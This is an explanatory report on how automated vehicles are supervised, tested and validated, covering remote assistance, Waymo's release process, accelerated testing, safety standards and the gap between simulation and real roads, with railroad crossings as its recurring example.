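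Automatic steering seems to affect drivers' attention most. In an earlier Volvo trial, drivers were less likely to lose focus when using cruise control alone than when driving manually, but their attention slipped once the car also steered, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

Attention warnings do not fully solve this. Malay Mail (2024) reports that 14 people who drove more than 19,300 km with Tesla's Autopilot set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every 5 km. They took about three seconds to respond, during which a car at 65 mph travels 87 metres. They usually responded by nudging the wheel, which does not show that a driver has looked at the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes people who multitasked while satisfying the system's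 checks.

Software also can't warn the driver about a problem it doesn't detect. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls it a "silent failure" when the software misjudges a hazard and so doesn't alert the driver to take over. It cites one experiment in which distracted drivers responded more slowly to a silent steering failure, and another in which people braked later than they did when driving manually. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) found that response times depended on how severe the steering failure was and how mentally busy the driver was. Its model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

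The evidence that more reliable software directly slows takeovers is weaker. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes the findings on reliability and takeover performance as inconclusive. The Volvo studies measured drivers getting used to a system, not the system improving.

Letting drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off may help keep them engaged. Owners of cars that allow this were 40–48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This survey is weaker evidence than the road trials because it recorded what people said they would do.

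### How remote assistance fails

A Level 4 car has no driver who could be distracted, but it may need advice from a remote worker. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 such workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo runs centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

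These figures do not show how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers on duty at all times could answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles Waymo drives. The true rate could be anywhere below that. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

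Waymo told the senator that a signal takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and remote workers in the US, and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. At 30 mph a car moves about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal if someone is steering it remotely. Tesla says its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. The delay matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because a person needs seconds to understand the scene. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) argues that delay harms advice less than remote driving because a car receiving advice still controls its own speed and brakes. It cites a warning by Cummings and colleagues that expecting a remote operator to take over within seconds at high speed would be unsafe.

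All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice to drive into an object it has detected. But it usually asks for advice because it cannot work out the answer itself, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong one. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo accepted a worker's wrong answer about a school bus and drove past its stop arms.

**Too many cars may request help at once.** Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area during the San Francisco power cut and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark traffic lights. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes ranking vehicles by how urgently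 they need attention, which could put a car stopped on a railway track ahead of one stopped behind a delivery van.

When remote help fails, people at the scene often have to deal with the problem. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) examines, police or firefighters had to contact the company's remote staff or switch off the self-driving system themselves.

A remote worker cannot correct an error that the car's software has not flagged. If Waymo's software failed to recognise the Bay Area construction zones in May 2026, as the company said it may have, nothing would have triggered a request for remote help before the cars entered them.

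## How is an automated driver tested before release?

Developers usually test a new version of driving software in five stages: replaying recorded drives, running interactive simulations, driving on a closed course, driving on public roads with a safety driver, and releasing the software to part of the fleet. The early stages are faster and cheaper but less realistic. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testers at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* and found that engineers return to earlier stages as the software changes. Waymo has published the fullest account of its testing.

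### From recorded drives to public roads

In a replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and check what it detects and plans. If a company has 500 recordings of flashing crossing lights, it can quickly find out whether the new version misses any that the old one detected. But the recording doesn't change in response to the software's plans. If the new version plans to drive on where the original car stopped, the next image still shows the view from a stopped car, so engineers learn that the plan was wrong but not what would have happened next.

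In an interactive simulator, the car moves according to the software's decisions, and other road users respond. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, compared with 271 million driverless miles on real roads by the end of June. One simulation starts as a copy of a real event in which a vehicle drives the wrong way, then continues with camera and lidar images that an AI model generates.

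Simulation is good at exposing planning errors. It could have exposed Waymo's 2025 school-bus fault, but only if a scenario had kept the car waiting for a loading bus long enough for the car to start moving again. A tester told Song and colleagues that software simulation cannot expose hardware failures or delays. The results also depend on how closely the simulator matches the road.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software, the simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving all use the same underlying AI model. This saves work, but the three could share the same flaws. If the model represents crossing lights poorly, the simulator may render them inaccurately and the Critic may not detect when the car fails to stop for them. Track tests and human reviewers provide a more independent check.

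Waymo (2020) described its closed course at Castle, a 113-acre site on a former air base in California. Engineers there repeat scenarios the cars have already passed in simulation, which tests the simulator as well as the car. If the real car stops two metres farther along than the simulated one, the simulator may have the wrong values for the brakes, tyres or sensor delays. Track tests are slow to set up, so they cover only a small fraction of the cases a simulator can.

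On public roads, a test car can encounter situations that nobody thought to simulate. In each new city, Waymo (2025) compares the car's performance with an established baseline and looks for local peculiarities. But *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that ordinary road testing does not cover rare incidents well. Suppose a test car goes over railroad crossings 1,000 times and the lights are flashing on one trip in 108, as at the 20-train crossing described earlier, or about nine times in all. If the new software fails on one in 100 encounters with flashing lights, these drives have only about a 9% chance of revealing the fault.

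### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves new software. Some concern procedures, such as whether the company has dealt with known bugs, and others concern driving. In the collision-avoidance tests, other road users create a conflict, and Waymo compares its software's response with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. The company also predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity, using real collisions, near misses and simulations of how other events could have ended. Another criterion covers improper stops and "strandings," after which staff have to retrieve the car.

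A train at a crossing would fall mainly under the criteria for following traffic rules and for situations with a high potential for injury. It does not fit neatly into the collision-avoidance tests, which cover conflicts with other vehicles and with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists.

The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can learn what Waymo measures but not how good the results must be. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide whether a system is ready.

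The board also decides how to release the software. It can start with part of the fleet, cap the miles driven, and allow fewer miles in places where it is less sure of the system. Before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, it carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Even so, its cars were driving into freeway construction zones by the following April.

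A staged release works best against faults that appear quickly. The software with the school-bus fault was already on most of Waymo's fleet before the first violation that the company traced to it.

### Turning a crossing into a test

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose a situation, such as a crossing gate starting to lower when the car is 40 metres from the stop line, instead of waiting for it to occur. They list what can vary, such as the car's speed, the delay between the first flash and the gate's movement, the position of the sun, the weather, the distance to the car behind, and whether a green traffic light is visible beyond the tracks. Each combination of values is a test case.

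A car that responds to the lights has more room to stop than one that waits for the gate, and the difference grows with speed. The table is based on the minimum legal gap of three seconds between the lights and the gate, a half-second response time and steady braking.

| Speed | Distance from the line when the lights start | Braking needed if the car responds to the lights | Braking needed if it responds only to the gate |
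|---|---|---|---|
| 23 mph | 71 m | 0.8 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 35 mph | 87 m | 1.5 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |
| 50 mph | 107 m | 2.6 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² |

At 23 mph the car can stop gently whether it brakes for the lights or waits for the gate, so a test at that speed would not reveal that the software had failed to recognise the lights. At 50 mph, a car that waits for the gate has to brake almost as hard as its tyres allow on a dry road, and the driver behind may hit it.

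Testing every combination of values is impractical, since ten values for each of six variables make a million cases. Engineers can sample values in proportion to how often they occur in recorded driving, but most of the resulting cases will be easy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the harder cases in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In tests where another vehicle cuts in, they rank each case by how hard the automated car would have to brake. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and sample the hardest remaining ones most densely.

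The method assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. The harder the case, the narrower the range of cases that count as similar. If the car passes every sampled case, the researchers can state how confident they are that it can handle the whole scenario.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, in 14 simulated scenarios. They aimed for 95% confidence, which took 36 cases for the cut-in scenario. They ran each case three times and counted any collision as a failure. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. When a person crossed the road away from a crosswalk, Autoware collided in 79% of runs.

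The researchers also tested a Tesla running FSD version 12.5.5 on a track, and it passed all ten cases. In five, a dummy car turned left across its path, and in the other five, a child-sized dummy crossed the road. They meant the test to demonstrate the method. Ten cases at about 20 mph provide little evidence about FSD, and Tesla has since replaced that version.

The assumption about similar cases can be wrong. In a later simulation, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle was in a particular position. A test with that vehicle slightly farther away would have missed the fault.

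Ranking cases by how hard the car must brake would also leave out some of the worst crossing failures. Joshua Brown's Tesla was stopped at the gate before it set off, and Lei Xing's was approaching at 9 mph. Neither car needed to brake hard, so testers using this ranking could dismiss both situations as trivial. They should also rank cases by how hard the signal is to recognise, and continue each crossing test until the train has passed.

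A crossing test should require more than avoiding a collision, because a car can ignore the lights and still cross ahead of the train. A better rule would require the car to stop before the line whenever it can do so comfortably, and otherwise to clear the tracks without stopping. Once stopped, the car would have to wait until the lights went out and the gates rose.

### Making rare events common

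Passing a set of scenarios does not give a crash rate, because the set does not show how often each scenario occurs in traffic. Engineers can estimate the rate by simulating ordinary traffic and counting the crashes, but a good driver crashes so rarely that they would need an enormous number of simulated drives. Accelerated testing solves this by making dangerous events more frequent and then correcting for the change. The statistical method is called importance sampling:

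estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all *n* drives, of *c* × *P*/*q*

Here *c* is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of that drive's events in real traffic, and *q* is their probability in the test. An event that the test makes 1,000 times more common therefore counts one-thousandth as much.

At a crossing with 20 trains a day, the lights come on during the last three seconds of a car's approach about once in 1,440 trips. A simulator could make this happen in half of the trips, and each of those trips would then get a weight of (1/1,440)/(1/2), or 1/720, to correct for the higher frequency. If the car wrongly drove on in 10 of 10,000 simulated trips, and the lights had come on in the last three seconds in all 10, the estimated rate would be 10/720 divided by 10,000, or one failure in 720,000 trips. If the simulator kept the lights at their normal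 frequency, engineers would have to simulate about 7.2 million trips to see ten failures.

The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023 by Feng, Sun and colleagues. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Most moments in traffic do not affect whether a crash happens, so they removed those moments from the training data, which were 99.78% of the time steps in their basic highway experiment.

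In that experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, the simulated car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests. Estimating that rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, would take about 190 million tests and produce around 30 crashes. The trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent and reached the same precision with an average of 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of tests didn't fall by a factor of 20,000 because the crashes had unequal weights, which adds uncertainty, so the estimate required nearly 300 crashes.

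Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware in virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision that would have required more than 20 million tests per track with natural traffic.

In 2026 work in Michigan, Liu and colleagues extended the approach to a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. They first checked that their simulated human drivers crashed at a realistic rate, which was 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. They then ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps and estimated its crash rate at roughly 3,000 per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The result doesn't measure the safety of Waymo's or Tesla's software, but it shows that the method can identify an unsafe system before it carries passengers.

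Reweighting corrects for how often events occur in the simulation, but it cannot add events that the simulation leaves out. Feng and colleagues varied the movement of vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or temporary changes such as roadworks. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so their crash rate includes no crashes in which the perception software missed something. If a simulated town has no railroad crossing, the estimated crash rate includes no crossing failures, however far the car drives.

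### Which standards organise the evidence

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software, such as a computer that fails while the car is on railroad tracks. Engineers identify such faults, estimate the risk, and design backups that keep it acceptably low.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, low sun may hide a flashing lamp from a working camera, or the planner may treat the lamp like a flashing red light at an ordinary junction. Many of the failures in this report appear to be of this kind. Under the standard, developers should consider both known and unknown scenarios, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes building the safety argument around the risk that remains in each.

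UL 4600 covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal explanation of how a company decided that its system was safe enough, together with the evidence. UL 4600 helps developers and reviewers find gaps in that explanation, but it sets no maximum crash rate.

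The United Nations' multi-pillar method uses a catalogue of scenarios, simulation, track tests, tests on real roads, an audit of the developer's safety management, and monitoring after release. It combines them so that one can make up for the weaknesses of another.

Liu and colleagues argue that the ISO and UL standards focus too much on the vehicle's own systems and too little on how it behaves in traffic. They want independent testers to examine the finished car without needing access to its software. This would make it harder for a company to choose only favourable tests, but testers would have more trouble finding the cause of a failure. Independent testing therefore works best alongside the standards' checks on the vehicle's own systems.

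### A safety case for crossings

To build a safety case, a developer starts with a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe in this city," and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The part on active crossings might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops for flashing crossing lights whenever it can stop comfortably before the line. |
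| Argument | The map tells the car where to look, the cameras detect the lights in time, and no other driving goal can override the stop. If the cameras cannot find the signal, the car stops before the line. |
| Evidence | A check of the map against the federal crossing inventory; detection rates by distance and weather; results from simulation and track tests; records of crossings on public roads. |
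| Assumption most likely to fail | The lights in the tests look like the lights the car will meet. |

Simulated tests of railroad crossings can mislead because recordings of the flashing lights are scarce and come mostly from places where the company already drives. Lamps in a new city may be older, dimmer or badly aimed. A simulator that copies the familiar lamps would repeat this bias, and thousands of successful runs would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

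The company can check this assumption after release. Whenever the car's sensors detect a train at a crossing with lights, the software should also have detected the flashing lights. If it did not, engineers can inspect the recording, even if the car stopped for another reason. This would reveal some missed signals before they led to a dangerous crossing.

Somebody also has to look for weaknesses in the argument. At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the teams that run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias, according to Favarò and colleagues. They all work for Waymo, so their review is less independent than an outside assessment.

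### Do test suites include railroad crossings?

None of the 14 scenarios that Liu and colleagues tested includes a railroad crossing. They chose the scenarios partly to cover common crash types, which made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021. Choosing by frequency makes sense for a short test, but it tends to exclude crossings, where collisions are rare and often fatal.

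Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, has a list of 50 driving scenarios. It demonstrated seven of them, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, including a highway merge, an unprotected left turn and a deer in the road. None of the seven was a railroad crossing, though one may appear elsewhere in the list or in another organisation's tests.

Consumer ratings such as Euro NCAP and its US and Chinese counterparts mostly assess crash protection and particular safety features like automatic emergency braking. A good score for braking behind a stopped car is not evidence that the software recognises a railroad crossing signal.

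A test suite for railroad crossings could build on existing work. In 2018 Neumeister and colleagues set out basic scenarios for an automated vehicle at a crossing, with high-level requirements for each. They left the detailed requirements for carmakers, railroads and officials to agree on. The Federal Railroad Administration's 2020 trials in Ohio showed that testers can stage an active crossing on a test track with a simulated train signal instead of a real train.

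## How far can simulation be trusted?

A simulated test is useful only if the car would do roughly the same thing on a real road. The difference between its behavior in simulation and on the road is called the simulation-to-reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead engineers. A simulator that is easier than the road hides failures that would happen in traffic, which gives engineers false confidence. A simulator can also produce false alarms, failures that would not happen on the road, and engineers then waste time on them or make the car worse by "fixing" them.

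### Where the gap comes from

Simulated camera and lidar data never match real data exactly. If the lamps at a simulated crossing are too bright, the software detects them from farther away than it would on the road. A simulated construction zone may also lack details found in a real one, such as cones that are dirty or have fallen over, and reflective bands that flare in the headlights at night.

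Errors in a simulator's vehicle physics change where the simulated car ends up. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but the wet road before a real crossing allows only 4. From 35 mph, the simulated car stops in 24.5 metres and the real one in 30.6. The extra 6 metres could put the front of the real car in the train's path.

Simulated road users may also behave unrealistically. Many simulators replay the traffic from a recorded drive. If the test car slows for a line of cones that the original car drove past, the replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the test car. At a crossing, simulated drivers may leave gaps when they queue, while real drivers fill the space beyond the tracks and trap a car on them.

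The largest errors can come from scenarios nobody thought to include. A developer may simulate every combination of lights and gates at a railroad crossing but leave out the flagger who directs traffic when the lights are broken. A construction-zone test may include cones and signs but no cones that a truck has knocked aside.

Researchers have put more effort into reducing the gap between simulation and reality than into finding out which parts of it matter. They tried to reduce the gap in 76% of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, mainly by making scenes, traffic or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as image quality and driving behaviour. More realistic images do not necessarily make the simulator's pass-or-fail results more accurate.

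### How to measure the gap

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in it and on a track. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small-scale car on indoor tracks and digital copies of both. They tested a modular system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor, and a neural network that steered directly from camera images. They also tried "mixed reality," in which the car drives on the real track while a computer adds virtual objects to its sensor data.

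| System and course | Failures of the real car | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, same course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Simulation overstated real-world performance in two of these cases and understated it in the third. On an easier course, both systems passed every run in simulation and in reality, so a comparison using only easy cases would have shown no difference between simulated and real results.

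To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then passed all eight runs, as the simulated one did, so the failures came from perception. The simulated car's physics were also wrong, but this affected how the car drove less than the perception errors did. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns and off by 14% on right turns, and it braked in 12% less distance than the real car.

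The failure rates come from a few runs with a small, slow car, so they do not apply to a robotaxi. Mixed reality could still suit crossing tests, because a real car on a test track could respond to a virtual train and gate. But a virtual warning light would not look dimmer in real sunlight unless engineers modelled that effect.

Matched tests can also expose faults in a simulator's physics. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated vehicle with a real one during rapid turns. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of the real roll (how far the body leans). The simulated vehicle reached 12.8 metres per second and the real one 5.6, which could explain a factor of about five in the acceleration. But a faster vehicle should also lean more, so the low roll is inconsistent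 with the high acceleration. This inconsistency can be seen only by comparing the simulated and real data.

Another method is to run the same detection software on real images and on synthetic copies of them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AETHER* with seven ways of recreating recorded street scenes. The detector in UniAD, a research driving system, scored 0.380 out of 1 on the real images. On the synthetic copies it scored between 0.107 and 0.265, a drop of at least 30%.

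Detection was harder on these synthetic images than on real ones, so simulated tests would tend to show failures that wouldn't happen on the road. But that is an average across kinds of objects, and the same simulator could still make crossing lamps too easy to see. To check this, a developer could record 1,000 real approaches with the lights flashing, recreate each one in simulation, and compare the distance at which the software first detects the lamps. Each real approach should be compared with its own recreation, because the software could miss the lamps 50 times in both sets but on different approaches.

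A company can also test its simulator by predicting how often an event will happen on the road and then counting how often it does. Suppose the simulator predicts that safety drivers will intervene five times in the next 200 construction zones, and they intervene 14 times. If the prediction were right, the chance of 14 or more interventions would be below 0.1%, so the simulator is almost certainly too easy. Crashes are much rarer, so checking a predicted crash rate takes far more driving.

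A simulator can predict the total number of interventions correctly but be wrong about where they happen. If it predicts 5 at crossings and 15 in construction zones, but drivers record 15 at crossings and 5 in construction zones, the total is still 20.

**Combining real and simulated tests.** Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use matched drives to correct an estimate of real performance. They had 138 real drives through intersections, a simulated version of each, and 781 further simulated drives. Their formula is:

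estimate = real average + *β* × (average of the extra simulated drives − average of the simulated versions of the real drives)

The factor *β* depends on how closely the simulated results track the real ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correction lowered the estimate by about 9%, because the cars in the 138 drives happened to keep farther apart than usual. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, so the 138 real drives gave the same precision as 807 would have without the simulator. In a similar test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulator added almost no precision.

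This is good evidence that a simulator can closely reproduce ordinary driving. Luo and colleagues point out that their method estimates averages and may miss rare dangers. If a car fails once in 1,000 drives, a sample of 138 drives has an 87% chance of containing no failures, and without one there is no real failure to compare with the simulator's results.

### Simulators built from recorded drives

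Neural reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene that a computer can show from new positions. One common method represents the street as many small, translucent blobs, each with its own position, shape and colour. A training program adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones. NVIDIA, Applied Intuition and Waabi use neural reconstruction, according to *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026).

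The method lets developers simulate real streets without building each one by hand. After a car fails at a crossing, engineers can reconstruct that crossing and test a new version of the software at several speeds.

The images become less reliable as the simulated car moves away from the path of the original drive, because the cameras never recorded the scene from those positions. *Argus* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim therefore keeps the car within 4 metres of the recorded path, roughly one lane to either side. This limit suits a straight approach to a crossing better than a construction zone, where the car may have to move into another lane.

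Li and colleagues measured this effect by starting UniAD 3 metres to one side of the recorded path. Its driving score fell from 0.52 to 0.25, although its detector worked almost as well. They therefore label each moment of a test as trusted or not, depending on how far the car has strayed from that path. Of the collisions that were the automated car's fault, 64% happened at a trusted moment. The other 36% may be due more to the simulator than to the car.

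They also ran 656 tests in which the other cars only replayed a recording, and 195 ended in a collision that was not the automated car's fault. In nearly all of these, a replayed car hit it from behind. When the other cars could brake, the number of such collisions fell to 9. The number that were the automated car's fault did not change significantly.

A developer who took the replayed collisions at face value might conclude that slowing down is dangerous and tune the car to do it less, which would be a mistake in a construction zone.

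A reconstruction also includes only what was recorded, so if the gates were up during the original drive, engineers have to add a lowered gate and flashing lamps themselves. Li and colleagues' simulator does not yet model traffic lights or weather.

### Simulators that generate the scene

A generative world model produces new video in response to the car's actions, instead of showing a recorded scene from a new angle. Waymo announced one in February 2026, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Because Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of videos, Waymo's model can generate scenes that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The model produces camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. It can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would sense.

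Generated scenes could help at crossings, where recordings of flashing lights are scarce. An engineer could take a dashcam clip of a lowered gate and change the weather or time of day. But Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely the car's failures in generated scenes match its failures on the road.

Engineers also have to choose the right scenes to simulate. One of Waymo's examples is a suburban cul-de-sac under stagnant flood water. Two months after Waymo gave this example, one of its cars drove into a flood in San Antonio because the software might slow for deep water on faster roads but not stop. A test in a cul-de-sac would not have revealed that fault.

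A learned simulator has the same long-tail problem as the driving software, because its training data also contain few examples of rare events. It might show both crossing lamps flashing together instead of alternately, or raise the gate before the train has passed, and the video could still look convincing.

Video that looks realistic can also respond inaccurately to the car's actions. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested two public driving models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips. Vista's video was slightly more realistic by the standard measure, but Vista carried out the manoeuvre it was given in only 33% of clips, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for random guessing.

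The models Vista (2024) and Epona (2025) were both poor at starting and stopping, the main actions in a crossing test. Vista's average position error stayed within half a lane for only 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds, while a car waiting for a train may have to stand still for a minute. Newer models may do much better.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one such model, trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. NVIDIA ran four driving systems through 501 scenes, once with reconstructed images and once with generated ones. The systems ranked in the same order both times. The generated video also stayed more realistic than the reconstruction when the car left the recorded path.

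This supports using generated scenes to compare versions of the software, but is weaker evidence of safety on the road. The reference was another simulator, and three of the four systems were the same model with different numbers of cameras, which makes their order fairly easy to reproduce. The order also doesn't show how often each system would crash in traffic. The video still became less realistic over time, scoring 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run and 268.4 in the last five, on a scale where lower is better.

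OmniDreams takes the positions of lanes, signs and moving objects from a simplified map. NVIDIA found that pasting an unusual object into the first image often caused visual errors because the map had no entry for it. The company trained a variant to handle such objects better. A crossing gate could cause the same problem if the map does not include it. NVIDIA's 5,000 evaluation clips include railroad crossings and construction zones, so each could be scored separately.

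In robotics, *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on object-handling tasks and found substantial gaps in how well they reproduced the robots' failures.

### When the simulator leaves out glare

Suppose a developer simulates approaches to a crossing with its gate down, and the car fails to stop once in 100,000 approaches. The simulator doesn't model glare from a low sun. On the real road, glare hides the gate in 1% of approaches, and in those the car fails to stop one time in ten.

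real failure rate = (0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001

The car therefore fails about once in 1,000 real approaches, a hundred times as often as in the simulator. Almost all of the risk comes from a condition missing from the simulator.

Running more simulations would not help. A billion runs would only measure the one-in-100,000 rate more precisely. Importance sampling cannot help either, because the simulator never produces the glare.

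Adding glare to the simulation gives an accurate estimate only if the glare is realistic. If the simulated glare is too mild and the car fails in it one time in 100, the estimate becomes about one failure in 9,000 approaches. That is much closer than the estimate without glare, but still only a ninth of the true rate.

Real tests can find the problem fairly quickly if testers know where to look. If they tested at random times of day, they would need about 3,000 approaches to a lowered gate for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they tested only when the sun hid the gate, they would need about 29. Engineers should therefore list the conditions that their simulator handles badly and test those first on a track or a real road.

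### What simulation does well

Simulation is the only safe way to repeat a near-collision with a train thousands of times. In a simulator, engineers can start the crossing lights when the car is 40 metres from the line, then 39, then 38, and find the distance at which the car should clear the tracks instead of braking.

Simulators are also good at catching regressions, where new software handles something worse than the old version did. Suppose the old version fails in 2 of 1,000 simulated crossings and the new one fails in 30 of the same crossings. The failure rates at real crossings may be quite different, but the simulator was identical both times, so the new software probably caused the increase. The comparison is less reliable if the new version depends on something the simulator renders badly, such as the faint shine of the rails.

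Simulation gives stronger evidence about planning than about perception. In the small-car tests, the gap between the simulated and real paths was 1.37 metres when the modular system had to detect the obstacles itself, but 0.25 metres when the planner received their exact positions. A planning fault like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall is therefore easier to find in a simulator than a failure to detect a crossing gate in glare.

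*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are not yet accurate enough for fully virtual testing. But it notes that testers on a proving ground cannot reproduce the same environmental conditions each time. A simulator can repeat the same rain and evening light exactly, even if it does not model them quite accurately.

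### How to check a simulator

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another, so assessors have to judge it against a particular claim. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for generative world models. The crossing examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the developer must show | Crossing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The video looks realistic. | The gate and lamps look real. |
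| 1 | The scene responds to the car's actions. | When the car brakes, the gate gets closer more slowly. |
| 2 | The developer has stated where and for how long the results are valid, and the simulator rejects other tests. | Results count only in dry daylight and for the first 30 seconds. |
| 3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the car caused a failure. | They can check whether the gate vanished from the video or the car ignored it. |
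| 4 | Within the stated limits, simulated results predict real ones. | Software that stops more reliably in the simulator also does so on a track. |

Vista and Epona both reached level 1. The researchers measured only part of level 2, which was how long the results hold. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

Testers usually check conventional simulators by comparing their results with physical tests. *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (International Alliance for Mobility Testing and Standardization, 2021) sets out a four-step method. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues point out in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation* that track results vary too. If a real car's stopping point varies by a metre from run to run, a one-metre difference from the simulator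 is little evidence of a simulator error. Testers therefore need to repeat the track test before they attribute the difference to the simulator.

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, and auditors must examine the manufacturers' safety management (UN News, 2026).

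The UN's earlier guidelines describe five properties of a credible simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using it have the right training and procedures, and whether it suits the system and conditions under test. The simulator in the glare example could do well on the first four, but it does not suit a crossing that faces the evening sun.

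The rules leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This flexibility is sensible, because a simulator may need to be accurate to 10 centimetres for parking but not for detecting a train. It also means two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulator. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by the motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

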